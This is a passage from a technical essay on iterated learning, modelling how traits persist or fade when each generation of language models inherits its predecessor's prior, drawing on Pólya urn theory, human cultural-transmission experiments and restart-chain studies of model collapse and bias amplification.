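The number m is now a fixed anchor that stands for whatever all generations share, such as an architecture or a body of human text that every model trains on. The inheritance weight w is the predecessor's share of the prior mean. At w = 0 the chain is the standard one, and at w = 1 the successor's prior mean is the predecessor's trait.

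The successor's posterior mean is (sμ + x)/(s + n), and x is nθ on average. Putting in μ gives

expected next trait = [(1 − w) s m + (n + ws) θ] / (n + s)

and subtracting m from both sides gives

expected next trait − m = [(n + ws) / (n + s)] × (θ − m)

The old factor was n/(n + s). The extra term, ws/(n + s), reaches the successor through its prior. In population genetics terms, the mutation rate falls from s/(n + s) to (1 − w)s/(n + s), so inheriting half of the prior mean halves the rate at which the anchor can reintroduce what the chain has lost. The formula holds both for learners who sample from the posterior and for learners who adopt its mean, because the samples average to that mean.

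The result doesn't depend on the trait being a proportion. *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information* (Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish, 2013) derives the rate of forgetting for learners who estimate the mean of a normal distribution. Its constant also has the form n/(n + s), where s is the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the prior. An inherited prior mean changes this constant in the same way.

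They also tested how n affects chains of people. Fifteen chains began with a falling line, and each ran until its members had switched to the rising line that people expect, or until it reached 11 generations. All five chains switched when each person saw four examples, but only four of ten did when each person saw 40. It made no difference whether the 40 were all distinct or four examples shown ten times each. With five chains per condition this is a rough test, but the result is in the direction the formula predicts.

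### How much inheritance slows forgetting

The table uses the earlier example, with an anchor of 0.1 and a first generation whose trait is 0.9. It compares a weak prior with plenty of data (s = 10, n = 90) and a strong prior with little data (s = 90, n = 10).

| w | Factor, weak prior | Half-life in generations | Expected trait after 10 | Factor, strong prior | Half-life in generations | Expected trait after 10 |
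|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 69 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 7.3 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 0.90 | 1 | infinite | 0.90 |

With the weak prior, inheriting half of the prior mean only doubles the half-life. The half-life grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − w), so most of the increase comes when w is close to 1. Raising w from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the half-life from 69 generations to 693.

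The reversal is sharper with the strong prior. When fixed, it removes 90% of the founder's influence in one generation, but when 90% of its mean comes from the predecessor, it removes only 9%. A strong prior keeps the learner near its starting point, which preserves the founder's influence when that starting point is the predecessor rather than the anchor.

A stronger prior doesn't always preserve more. At w = 0.9, the strong prior still preserves less than the weak one, because the tenth that comes from the anchor counts as nine observations instead of one. If w stays the same and s keeps growing, the factor falls towards w but never below it, whereas with a fixed prior it falls towards zero.

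As long as w is below 1, the average trait eventually returns to the anchor of 0.1, but individual chains wander further from it than they would under a fixed prior. With the weak prior and learners who sample, the long-run standard deviation of the trait is 0.09 at w = 0, 0.12 at w = 0.5 and 0.21 at w = 0.9. Departures from the anchor also last longer, because they fade at the slow rate in the table.

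### Full inheritance with a prior of constant strength

At w = 1 the anchor drops out of the formula, so the expected next trait equals the current one. If a set of chains starts at 0.9, their average will stay at 0.9.

The individual chains don't stay there, because drift still moves them and nothing now pulls them back. A convenient measure of the remaining variation is θ(1 − θ), which is zero when the trait is always or never present. For learners who sample, it shrinks on average by this factor in each generation:

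[1 − n/(n + s)²] × (n + s)/(n + s + 1)

The bracketed term in the factor accounts for the finite data, and the fraction after it accounts for sampling from the posterior. With s = 10 and n = 90, the factor is 0.981, so the variation halves in about 36 generations. If learners adopt the posterior mean instead, this removes the randomness from sampling, and the variation takes about 77 generations to halve. In both cases, each chain drifts towards 0 or 1. The average across chains stays at 0.9, so nine in ten approach 1 and one in ten approaches 0.

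Learners with no prior end up in the same place, as the earlier discussion of copying showed. A fully inherited prior slows the drift but doesn't affect its direction. Here, a stronger prior does preserve more variation. With s = 90 and n = 10, the variation takes about 63 generations to halve for learners who sample, and about 690 for those who adopt the mean.

Blythe illustrates the mechanism with a model of a single speaker, who remembers a fixed number of occasions on which one of several competing words was used. To speak again, the speaker picks one of these memories at random, repeats the word, and stores the new use in place of another randomly chosen memory. Nearly all the memories carry over from one step to the next, but because each new use replaces an old one, one word eventually fills the memory.

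*The Rescaled Pólya Urn* (Aletti and Crimaldi, 2019) proves the corresponding result for an urn of coloured balls. At each step, someone draws a ball, the existing contents shrink by a constant proportion, and the urn gains new balls of the colour drawn. The urn ends up with one colour, and the probability that a given colour is the one that remains equals its share at the start. A chain in which each learner sees one observation and adopts the posterior mean follows exactly this rule.

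They also study an urn that contains some permanent balls, which never shrink and so act as the anchor. The mixture in the urn then fluctuates forever, but its expected distance from the mixture of permanent balls falls by a constant factor at each draw, and the long-run share of each colour among the draws matches the permanent balls. This holds however few permanent balls there are. So a chain with w = 0.99 behaves very differently in the long run from one with w = 1, although nobody could tell the two apart over a few dozen generations.

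### When the whole posterior becomes the next prior

If the prior has the same strength in every generation, each handover discards some information. In the example, a learner finishes with a posterior worth 100 observations, and its successor starts with a prior worth only 10. A developer who keeps training the same weights might discard much less.

Suppose each model's whole posterior becomes the next model's prior, and each successor trains on 90 new observations. If the founder's beliefs are worth 10 observations, its first successor's are worth 100 after training, the second's are worth 190, and the tenth's are worth 910. Each new batch is therefore a smaller share of the total.

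For learners who sample, this chain is a Pólya urn, which has no shrinking. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The founder corresponds to an urn with nine balls for the trait and one against, and each generation corresponds to 90 draws. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the main theorem, which is that the share of each colour always settles, but at a random value. For this urn, that value follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, the same as the founder's.

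By the formula for that distribution, about one chain in seven freezes below 0.8 and more than a third freeze above 0.95. The chains freeze quickly, with the first generation after the founder accounting for nine tenths of the eventual variance. After ten generations, the trait will typically move by only another 0.01, however long the chain runs. Chains of learners that adopt the posterior mean also freeze at a random value, though usually closer to 0.9.

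Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of the random limit, and that economists rediscovered it under the name "lock-in". Their usage is looser than the sense that also requires a locked-in trait to survive ordinary further training. The Pólya urn model doesn't test for that survival because it includes no attempt to remove anything.

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) sets out another way to look at the result. Draws from a Pólya urn have the same probabilities as flips of a biased coin whose bias someone picked from the Beta distribution before the first flip. So we can't tell from a chain's record whether its trait formed along the way or the chain was estimating a real quantity from the start.

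It also means that part of the convergence theorem still holds. If a thousand chains began with the same founder, their final traits would be distributed according to the founder's prior. In the standard theorem, even a single chain visits every value in proportion to the prior, given enough time, but here each chain stays where it froze. A developer with one line of models sees one draw from the founder's prior and cannot find out what the others would have been.

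### The same evidence counted twice

The trait freezes because each successor counts its predecessor's evidence twice, once in the prior it inherits and once in the training examples. Suppose the founder made ten observations of the world, nine of which showed the trait, and then wrote 90 training examples. Its successor starts with the founder's beliefs, adds the 90 examples, and ends up as confident as if it had made 100 observations. But the 90 examples add no information about the world, because they came from the founder, whose beliefs were already in the prior.

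The error compounds with each successor. The founder's estimate of 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.09, which is reasonable after ten observations. By the tenth successor, the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.01, although the evidence about the world is still the original ten observations.

A learner goes wrong when it starts from its predecessor's posterior and then treats the predecessor's output as independent evidence about something other than the predecessor's writing. Inheriting the posterior would be ordinary Bayesian learning if each generation gathered 90 fresh observations from the world, and the tenth successor's confidence would then be justified. Inheriting it is also sound if the successor is only trying to predict what its predecessor will write.

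In the strong-prior example at w = 0.9, the predecessor's trait has a weight of 0.91 in the successor's expected trait: 0.81 through the prior and 0.10 through the data. The anchor has the remaining 0.09.

A chain with a fixed prior is also repetitive, because every learner applies the same prior. With inheritance, the repetition remains, but each learner adds its predecessor's estimate instead of the shared prior. Neither kind of chain is a good way to learn about the world from a founder's ten observations.

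### Can a higher-level prior rescue the theorem?

A defender of the theorem can reply that the real prior never changed. On this view, a hypothesis consists of both the trait θ and the prior mean μ that the learner started with. Every learner has the same higher-level prior, which combines a distribution P(μ) over prior means with a distribution P(θ | μ) over traits given each mean. Each learner infers both μ and θ from its predecessor's output. The proof of the convergence theorem doesn't limit what a hypothesis may contain, so it still applies. The chain therefore converges to P(μ) P(θ | μ), regardless of the founder's μ and θ.

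This is more than a formal trick where the inherited prior reaches the successor through data.

 Take a successor that starts from random weights, with a fixed prior worth s₀ observations and centred on m. It reads N observations from its predecessor in pretraining and another n in fine-tuning. When fine-tuning begins, it has a prior of strength s = s₀ + N, and the predecessor's share of the prior mean is w = N/(s₀ + N). Putting these into the factor gives

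(n + ws) / (n + s) = (n + N) / (n + N + s₀)

This is the standard factor for a learner with a fixed prior of weight s₀ who sees n + N observations, so the inherited prior is equivalent to data received earlier.

The weak-prior example at w = 0.9 corresponds to a fixed prior worth one observation, with nine observations in pretraining and 90 in fine-tuning. For learners who sample, the theorem gives the exact long-run distribution. Its mean is still 0.1, but 12.5% of it lies above 0.3, compared with 4% for a fixed prior worth ten observations. The defender is right about the long-run distribution, but the half-life is 69 generations under either description.

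The argument requires each learner to infer μ from a finite sample, because only then can its μ differ from its predecessor's. Copying weights removes that step. In the model with w = 1 and constant strength, a chain at 0 or 1 stays there. If 30% of chains are at 0 and 70% at 1, the same is true a generation later, and any other split would be just as stable. There is therefore no unique stationary distribution, and the split depends on the chains' starting traits.

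According to Griffiths and Kalish, a chain with finitely many states is ergodic if its table of transition probabilities has exactly one eigenvalue of size 1. With two languages, the other eigenvalue is 1 minus the sum of the two switching probabilities. In the "Gavagai" example it is 0.4, the factor by which the gap shrank in each generation. If no learner ever switches, this eigenvalue is also 1, and the first speaker's language lasts forever. The factor (n + ws)/(n + s) plays the same role in this model, and it equals 1 exactly when w = 1.

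The theorem is even further from applying when each model passes on its whole posterior. The chain can then settle at any value between 0 and 1. Because the prior only gets stronger, the chain never returns to the same full state and has no stationary distribution.

No learner in a chain of exact copies would ever apply a higher-level prior, even if we defined one as a distribution over possible founders. That distribution would describe how the founder came about, whereas the prior in the theorem matters because every generation applies it again.

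### Noise and outside data

The chain lacks a unique stationary distribution only when every successor copies its predecessor's prior mean exactly, and a little noise restores one. Suppose one successor in a hundred takes its prior mean from the anchor, and the rest take it from their predecessor. Then w averages 0.99, and the founder's influence must eventually fade. With the weak prior, though, that influence has a half-life of 693 generations.

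Pemantle discusses a more extreme case, named after Bernard Friedman. Each draw adds many balls of the colour drawn and a few of the other. Even if it adds 1,000 of the colour drawn and one of the other, the share of each colour is certain to approach one half. Pemantle notes that many people find this counterintuitive, but it is less so given how slowly the share converges. On average, the distance from one half falls in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power −2/1001. Halving that distance takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws as have already happened, so a chain can have a unique limit and never come near it in practice.

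Outside data are usually more effective. Let each generation also see k observations from a source that doesn't depend on the predecessor, such as newly written human text, in which the trait appears at rate q. The factor becomes (n + ws)/(n + s + k), and the average trait comes to rest at

[(1 − w) s m + k q] / [(1 − w) s + k]

With full inheritance this is q, so the destination depends only on the outside data and no longer on the prior. For the weak prior at w = 1, the half-life is 7.3 generations with ten outside observations per generation, close to that of the standard chain, and about 70 generations with one.

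The same ten observations change the trait much less if each generation inherits the whole posterior. Suppose the expected trait again starts at 0.9, with a founder worth ten observations and outside data that show the trait at a rate of 0.1. If the prior's strength stays constant, the expected trait falls to 0.41 after ten generations. If the posterior accumulates, it falls only to 0.70, and after a hundred generations it is still 0.58. Each further halving of the gap between the expected trait and the outside rate takes about a thousand times as many generations as have already passed. For the outside data to keep the same influence, they would have to grow along with the accumulated prior.

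Research on model collapse, the decline in quality and variety when models train repeatedly on model output, supports the general form of this result. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises earlier work in which repeated retraining stayed stable if enough real data remained in the mix. Adding each generation's output to the existing data, rather than replacing that data, also avoided collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), each generation of a diffusion model, a type often used to generate images, trained on a mixture of fresh data and its predecessor's output, and the distribution remained stable when 90% of the data was fresh.

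Fresh data may not bring a chain all the way back to the source. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates four sources of error in such a chain and shows that one of these, truncation, is enough to cause progressive drift away from the real data on its own. In the formula above, a systematic error that every generation repeats would act like the anchor m and keep the resting point away from q. These studies track whole output distributions rather than single traits, so they provide little evidence about the size of w.

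### Measuring the inheritance weight

Nobody has yet measured w for a real language model. The values 0.5 and 0.9 are illustrative, and the half-lives in the table are not forecasts for any developer's models.

There may not be a single value of w to measure. When a developer copies the predecessor's weights, w starts at 1 for every trait they encode, and any forgetting comes from later training on outside data. But if the developer goes back to the predecessor's base model, as DeepSeek did, w through the weights is 1 for traits of the base model and 0 for traits that arose in fine-tuning. The worked model also treats w, s and n as independent settings, but the finding that penalties on weight change can strengthen subliminal learning suggests that they interact in real networks.

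Even a trait that never fades would not establish that w is high, because a chain with a fixed prior can also preserve a trait indefinitely. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that this happens if each learner gets slightly more data than the last. With finitely many hypotheses, the amount of data needs to grow only logarithmically with the generation number for every learner in an endless chain to have, say, a 99% chance of acquiring the founder's hypothesis. For a continuous quantity like θ, their result requires growth a little faster than linear, or roughly logarithmic growth if learners choose their teachers at random. A developer who kept enlarging the synthetic part of the training data could therefore preserve a trait with w at zero.

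A comparison of two chains would separate these explanations. Both would use the same amounts of data, but in one every generation would restart from the same weights, and in the other each would start from its predecessor's. If f₀ is the share of the gap that survives a generation in the restart chain, and f₁ the share that survives in the carry-over chain, the formula for the factor gives

w = (f₁ − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

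If 90% of the gap survives with restarts and 99% without, w is 0.9. *SIGMA* (2026) describes experiments that use this pair of chains to test whether passing on the weights makes outputs narrow faster than passing on data alone. The language models in these experiments train on a constant-size mixture of real and synthetic text. The same design would work for a single trait if the measurements were precise enough. If the true value of f₁ were 0.98 instead of 0.99, w would be 0.8 and the half-life would be 34 generations instead of 69, so an error of one percentage point in measuring a single generation would change the forecast by a factor of two.

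## What theories of human learning say when biases differ or change

People bring different expectations to the same learning task, and their expectations change with experience. Well before developers trained language models on one another's output, researchers who study human language therefore had reason to doubt that learners share a fixed prior. Two papers at a 2009 cognitive science conference, two years after Griffiths and Kalish published their proof, showed how easily a population's languages can stop matching its prior.

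### More than one teacher

Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, simulated learners who choose among three hypotheses about which of three signals is most common. When each generation had one learner, who sampled a hypothesis from the posterior, the chain's long-run distribution matched the prior, as the theorem predicts. They then put two learners in each generation, who saw the same data and chose hypotheses independently, and the next generation learned from their combined output. The long-run distribution then differed from the prior, even though every learner had the same prior.

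The mismatch arises because each learner assumes that a single hypothesis produced all the data, when two different ones may have. This violates the theorem's requirement that learners use correct likelihoods. Ferdinand and Zuidema conclude that convergence to the prior is the exception, since it requires learners who know every possible source of their data. In their simulations, though, the results still roughly matched the prior when it was only slightly biased and the hypotheses made similar predictions.

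At the same conference, Kenny Smith reported a larger effect in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (2009). In one of his examples, each learner hears three utterances and chooses between two grammars. Speakers produce the other grammar's utterance 5% of the time, and the prior gives grammar 1 a probability of 0.6. If each learner has one teacher, 60% of the population ends up with grammar 1. If each utterance comes from a different, randomly chosen teacher, the outcome depends on how common grammar 1 is in the first generation. If its share starts above about 44.65%, it ends up at 98%, and if it starts below that, it ends up at only about 3%.

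This happens because learners exaggerate majorities. Suppose a learner hears two utterances typical of grammar 1 and one typical of grammar 2. The majority is only two to one, but because errors are rare, the data are 19 times as probable under grammar 1. With the prior included, the learner adopts grammar 1 with probability 0.97. The more common grammar therefore becomes more common in each generation. More data strengthen the effect. If the two grammars start out equally common, grammar 1 reaches 82% when learners hear two utterances and 98% when they hear three.

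So a founding generation can have a permanent influence even when all learners share a prior that never changes. The influence is permanent only because Smith assumes an infinitely large population. In a finite one, chance would eventually carry the grammars across the threshold. Smith also points out that the learners are naive. If they allowed for different speakers using different grammars, the theorem might hold again.

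Learners can also misjudge a single teacher. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) describes jurors who vote one after another, each seeing the previous vote. They all heard the same trial, and each starts 60% confident in the plaintiff's case. But they treat the previous vote as separate evidence that is right 90% of the time. In the long run, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff. The jurors count the evidence from the trial twice, much as a model counts evidence twice when it inherits its predecessor's beliefs and then learns from the predecessor's output.

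### Learners with different priors

Ferdinand and Zuidema also gave the two learners in each generation different priors. When the learners sampled, the result was the average of what each kind would produce in a population of its own.

Navarro and colleagues found that this does not always hold. In their simplest case, each learner hears ten sentences, some of which follow a grammatical rule, and produces ten for the next learner. Half the learners have a weak prior in favour of the rule, and the other half have a strong prior against it. The prior strengths below are measured in observations, as before.

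| Learners | Prior mean | Prior strength | Sentences following the rule, in a chain of their own kind | In the mixed chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prior | 0.67 | 3 | 67% | 36% |
| Strong prior | 0.09 | 11 | 9% | 17.5% |
| Average of both | 0.38 | – | 38% | 27% |

Mixing the two kinds moves the weak-prior learners by 31 percentage points and the strong-prior learners by less than nine. The mutation rate from the first section, u = s/(n + s), explains the 27%. It measures how hard a learner pulls the chain towards its own prior mean, and with ten sentences it is 3/13, or 0.23, for a weak prior and 11/21, or 0.52, for a strong one. The mixed chain settles at the average of the two prior means, weighted by these rates:

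(0.23 × 0.67 + 0.52 × 0.09) / (0.23 + 0.52) = 0.27

If both kinds of learner had equally strong priors, the weights would be equal and the result would be a simple average. Navarro and colleagues suggest that this is why Ferdinand and Zuidema saw no distortion.

A small minority with strong priors can have a large effect on a population. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference about the rule and 5% had a prior worth 101 observations in its favour. The population followed the rule almost 80% of the time. The formula gives 78% if each learner hears 100 sentences, but only 61% if each hears ten. With more data, all learners rely less on their priors, but this reliance falls faster for those with weak priors. A learner with the strong prior has about five times as much influence as one with no preference when each hears ten sentences, and about 26 times as much when each hears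 100. When learners picked the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the same 5% led the whole population to adopt the rule almost completely within 100 generations.

The average shifts only if the strongest priors are mostly on one side. If they are balanced, the learners still become more alike, but the average stays about the same.

Navarro and colleagues also tested the idea on people. They asked 320 participants in the United States and Australia who would be Australia's prime minister after the 2016 election. Participants chose from four names after reading a recommendation from a friend who followed Australian politics but had been drinking. Only two of the four, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten, were plausible. About 60% of the Americans took the friend's advice, whereas 58% of the Australians chose Turnbull, largely regardless of the advice.

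The researchers then built chains from these answers by using one person's answer as the next person's advice. In chains of Americans, Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, was the most common answer (42%), followed by Turnbull (30%). Making 10–20% of the chain Australian was enough to make Turnbull the most common answer.

The experiment supports the main prediction, that people who ignore advice influence those who follow it more than the reverse. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because Turnbull started only 12 points behind and nobody took part in an actual chain. Even the all-American chain did not recover its members' prior. Other Americans whom the researchers asked directly gave Brown an average probability of only 23%.

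### Biases that learners acquire

The learners discussed so far keep the same prior throughout their lives, but children's expectations about language change. By the age of three, English-speaking children tend to assume that a new name for an object applies to other objects of the same shape, rather than the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias.

In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Linda Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) taught the shape bias to eight 17-month-olds, who were too young to have acquired it already. Once a week for seven weeks, each child played with four pairs of unfamiliar objects while an adult used names such as "dax" and "zup" for them. The objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in everything else. The final test began two weeks after the last session. An experimenter held up a new object, gave it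 a new name, and asked the child for another one.

The child could choose an object that matched in shape, colour or texture. Trained children chose the matching shape 70% of the time, compared with 34% for eight untrained children, which is what guessing would produce.

Parents reported that the trained children also learned an average of 41 new object names at home over eight weeks, compared with 14 for the untrained children. A second experiment repeated the training with new children and got a similar result. Children did not acquire the bias if they played with the same objects without hearing names, or if they learned names for pairs that matched in colour or texture. The groups were small, but these controls make it likely that the trained children learned a general rule about names from four examples.

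Hierarchical Bayesian models describe this kind of learning as drawing conclusions at two levels, about each word and about words in general. Suppose a child starts out 10% confident in a rule that all names go with shape. Without the rule, each name is equally likely to go with shape, colour or texture. Four names that all go with shape have a probability of 1 under the rule and 1/81 without it, so hearing them raises the rule's probability to 90%. The probability that a fifth name will go with shape rises from 40% to 93%. These figures are illustrative and were not fitted to the experiment.

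Learners can acquire the strength of a prior in the same way as its direction. In the course notes *Hierarchical learning*, Kenny Smith describes a learner who works out from experience how much variation to expect between competing words. In *Simulating Language 7*, a lecture from the same course, Kirby offers the hunch that researchers greatly underestimate how much such learned biases explain.

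The child's prior for the fifth name therefore depends partly on how adults taught the first four. In a chain of learners, a slight shape bias could grow stronger over generations. The bias would make shape-based names easier to learn, the vocabulary would come to contain more of them, and the next generation would acquire a stronger bias. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, proposes modelling this loop and notes that evolutionary models of it were lacking.

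The convergence theorem can still apply to a chain of learners whose biases are learned, if they all share a higher-level prior. Children come close to meeting this condition because each has to learn the shape bias anew from the words they hear. If adults stopped naming objects by shape, the next generation would have no evidence from which to learn it.

### Biases that evolve alongside language

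Learning cannot supply the whole prior, because a learner needs some expectations to begin with. In people, some of these expectations come from genes, which evolve. *Culture Shapes the Evolution of Cognition* (Thompson, Kirby and Smith, 2016) models how genetic biases and languages evolve together.

The simplest version has two types of language. Each learner has a set of genes, 100 for example, and the share that favours type 1 is the learner's prior probability for type 1. The learner hears utterances, with occasional errors, from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation and picks the more probable type. Learners whose language matches that of others in their generation have more offspring. The offspring inherit the genes, with a few random mutations, but have to learn the language themselves.

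Kirby describes two runs of the model, one in which the first learners had no bias and one in which they could learn only type 1. In both runs, the language the first generation heard had a slight majority of type 1. Both ended with almost everyone speaking type 1, although their genes favoured it only weakly. When the modellers removed culture, so that genes alone determined each learner's language, strong constraints evolved.

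Suppose a learner hears two utterances, each with a 5% chance of being an error. If one indicates type 1 and the other type 2, they cancel out, and the learner picks whichever type its prior favours. A learner with a prior of 0.51 for type 1 therefore picks type 1, while a learner with a prior of 0.49 picks type 2. In a population where most speak type 1, the first learner has the advantage, so natural selection quickly favours a slight bias. Kirby calls this unmasking, because culture exposes a tiny genetic difference to selection.

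A learner with a prior of 0.99 has no further advantage over one with a weaker bias. Both pick type 1 when the utterances conflict and follow the data when they agree, so they end up with the same language. Selection therefore cannot favour the stronger bias, an effect called masking. Random mutations push the genes back towards an even mix, so any strong bias decays. Thompson and colleagues conclude that weak biases should be the default assumption wherever culture is involved.

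In this example, masking depends on learners picking the most probable language. A learner who sampled from its posterior would choose type 1 after conflicting utterances 99% of the time with the strong bias and 51% with the weak one, so selection would favour the strong bias. Kirby reports that the finding held across many variants of the model, but it also depends on what counts as success. Smith reviews models in which the fastest learners have the advantage. In those models, every increase in bias affects success, and strong constraints can evolve.

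Whether learners evolve biases towards particular linguistic features depends partly on how fast the language changes. In a model by Chater, Reali and Christiansen, even modest rates of change favoured learners with no bias. De Boer and Thompson pointed out that the model penalised bias heavily. An unbiased learner needed two attempts on average to acquire either form of a linguistic feature. A biased learner needed 1.25 for the form it favoured and five for the other. Without this imbalance, moderate change made much less difference.

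### Genes and copied weights

In Thompson and colleagues' model, learning never changes what a parent passes on biologically. Even if a parent with a prior of 0.51 speaks type 1 all its life, its child still starts with a prior of 0.51, barring mutation. The child learns the language only from utterances.

Copied weights combine the two channels, and this can turn a weak bias into a strong constraint in two generations without any selection. Suppose a learner with a prior of 0.51 for type 1 hears one type-1 utterance, again with a 5% chance of error. Its posterior for type 1 is 0.95. If its successor starts from that posterior and hears another type-1 utterance, it ends at 0.997. The first learner would have picked type 2 after a single type-2 utterance, but a third learner that starts at 0.997 would still pick type 1 after two type-2 utterances.

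Only half of the finding carries over to language models. A weak bias can still shape the whole chain, especially if models tend to choose the most probable answer. But the argument against strong constraints relies on mutation to weaken them, and copying weights introduces no random mutations. Later training can still weaken an inherited bias, but there is no longer a reason to expect it to stay weak.

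Masking could still matter when developers test their models. If the data or the prompt clearly favours one answer, a model with a weak bias and a model with a strong one may both give it. A developer choosing between the models based on those answers could not tell which would be harder to change later. Tests with ambiguous or contrary evidence would be more informative.

Human genes change slowly compared with languages, so a fixed prior is a reasonable approximation of the innate part of people's priors over the few generations that most studies of iterated learning cover. But when developers build each model from the last one's weights, the prior can change with every release.

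The results on mixed priors apply most directly when consecutive models start from unrelated weights. The generations with the strongest priors should then have the most influence on the chain. But the formula assumes that each learner's prior is independent of its predecessor's, so it doesn't cover copied weights. The results on several teachers don't depend on inheritance, and could apply whenever a model learns from mixed sources as if they were a single source.

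A child who learns the shape bias most resembles a model that starts from random weights and has its predecessor's text in its pretraining data, since both must learn the bias from data. In a restart chain, the starting weights play much the same role as genes. They may contain strong biases, but no generation's learning changes them.

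## Experiments in which every generation restarts from the same model

Most experiments that train language models on one another's output over several generations use restart chains, in which each generation starts from a fresh copy of the same model. The generations therefore share a fixed prior, which the convergence theorem requires but real successors may lack.

Restart chains can therefore show how well the theorem describes language models when its main assumption holds. They can also show how quickly the influence of a chain's starting point fades when only data passes between generations. This rate gives f₀, the share of a gap that survives one generation, which is one of the two numbers needed to estimate the inheritance weight w.

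### Applying the theorem to language models

In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues applied iterated-learning theory to language models that learn from their own output, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In their version, each learner picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability and uses it in a task before teaching the next learner. The task, which could be a filter on the text or a judge that ranks answers, rules out the hypotheses that fail at it. Ren and colleagues proved that if all learners share one prior, the chain settles on a single hypothesis, a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the task. A hypothesis that starts out only slightly less probable can disappear.

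The proof treats each generation's data as a large sample that matches its expected average. Small samples also cause some switches by chance, which is why learners of this kind in the two-language example still spoke the less favoured language about 5% of the time. The result therefore predicts the direction a chain moves better than it predicts exactly where the chain ends.

In the main tests, every generation was the same model with the same weights and a new prompt, so the prior was fixed. In one task, the model was given a few observations of which groups of objects turned on a light. It inferred a rule that labelled each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", then used that rule to generate new observations for the next generation's prompt. Within a few generations, the model put almost all its probability on one of the 243 possible rules.

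To check that the prior influenced which rule prevailed, the researchers introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made rules in which the screen was "off" more probable before the model saw any evidence. When the observations gave only weak evidence against the bias, the probability of "off" rose to nearly 1 for five of the six bias strengths tested. Stronger evidence slowed or prevented this rise.

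In another task, the model wrote 20 acronyms in each generation after reading the previous 20. Language models favour acronyms that are also common words. The starting sets contained 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 such acronyms. By the end, common words made up more than 92% of the output in four of the five chains and 44% in the chain that began with two. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms kept the share of common words between 22% and 50%.

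The researchers also ran a test in which the weights did change, putting a Llama 2 model through repeated rounds of preference training while another model judged its answers for helpfulness. The answers grew longer, in line with a known bias of language models, and telling the judge to prefer concise answers limited the growth. This is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the weights carried over from round to round and because the judge's preferences could have caused the trend.

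Ren and colleagues recognise that the models in a real chain may not have identical priors. They ran some chains in which different models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, took turns, and the biases still grew. They conclude that biases can grow as long as the learners' priors lean in the same direction. That makes the theory more widely applicable, but each model in these mixed chains still had a fixed prior, so nothing a predecessor learned could change what its successor favoured before reading the prompt.

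### Ten generations of ordinary text

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory by fine-tuning 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. They began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on them. They restarted from the base model to separate the effect of the data from drift in the weights and to give every learner the same prior. They ran each condition five times with different random seeds.

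Their main measure was compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar forms. For each pair of sentences, they calculated one distance from the roles the sentences contain, such as giver, gift and recipient, and another from their grammatical structure. The score is the rank correlation between the two distances. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are close on both, so this pair raises the score. A score of 1 means the two distances rank all pairs in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. Human-written text averages 0.43.

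The table gives the average scores for LLaMA-2:

| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Very regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues had predicted the rise and fall, based on research on human languages. Repeated learning favours simple systems, which at first makes a language more regular. If nobody needs to communicate with it, the language then becomes too simple to express many differences in meaning.

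The initial rise could also have come from cleaning up irregularities in the original text. To test this, the researchers wrote a grammar in which every past tense ends in "-ed" and each role always has the same position, then started another set of chains with text from it. The score still rose, but only by 0.02. The five ordinary chains differed from one another by up to 0.04 at generation 10, so this is weak evidence about what caused the rise.

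The regular text provides better evidence of forgetting. The two starting texts' scores were 0.11 apart, but after ten generations the chains' scores were only 0.02 apart. The theorem predicts this convergence for chains with a shared prior. If the starting text had a lasting influence, the chains that began with regular text should have stayed ahead. If the gap shrank by a constant factor, about 84% of it survived each generation, for a half-life of about four generations. This is only a rough value of f₀ for one measure.

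It is less certain that the chains had reached their resting point. The ordinary chains' score fell by 0.07 between generations 7 and 10. Guo and colleagues fitted a curve to the rates of change, and according to that curve the chains would be 95% of the way there only by generation 17. The scores at generation 10 could therefore be similar partly because of when they were measured.

The path is also harder to explain than the endpoint. In the standard model of a single trait, the average moves steadily towards the prior mean. Here it first moved away from its eventual endpoint. Guo and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues' theory, which predicts steady amplification, doesn't explain this either. This may be because the score combines many features of language, and the influence of their starting values fades at different speeds along the chain.

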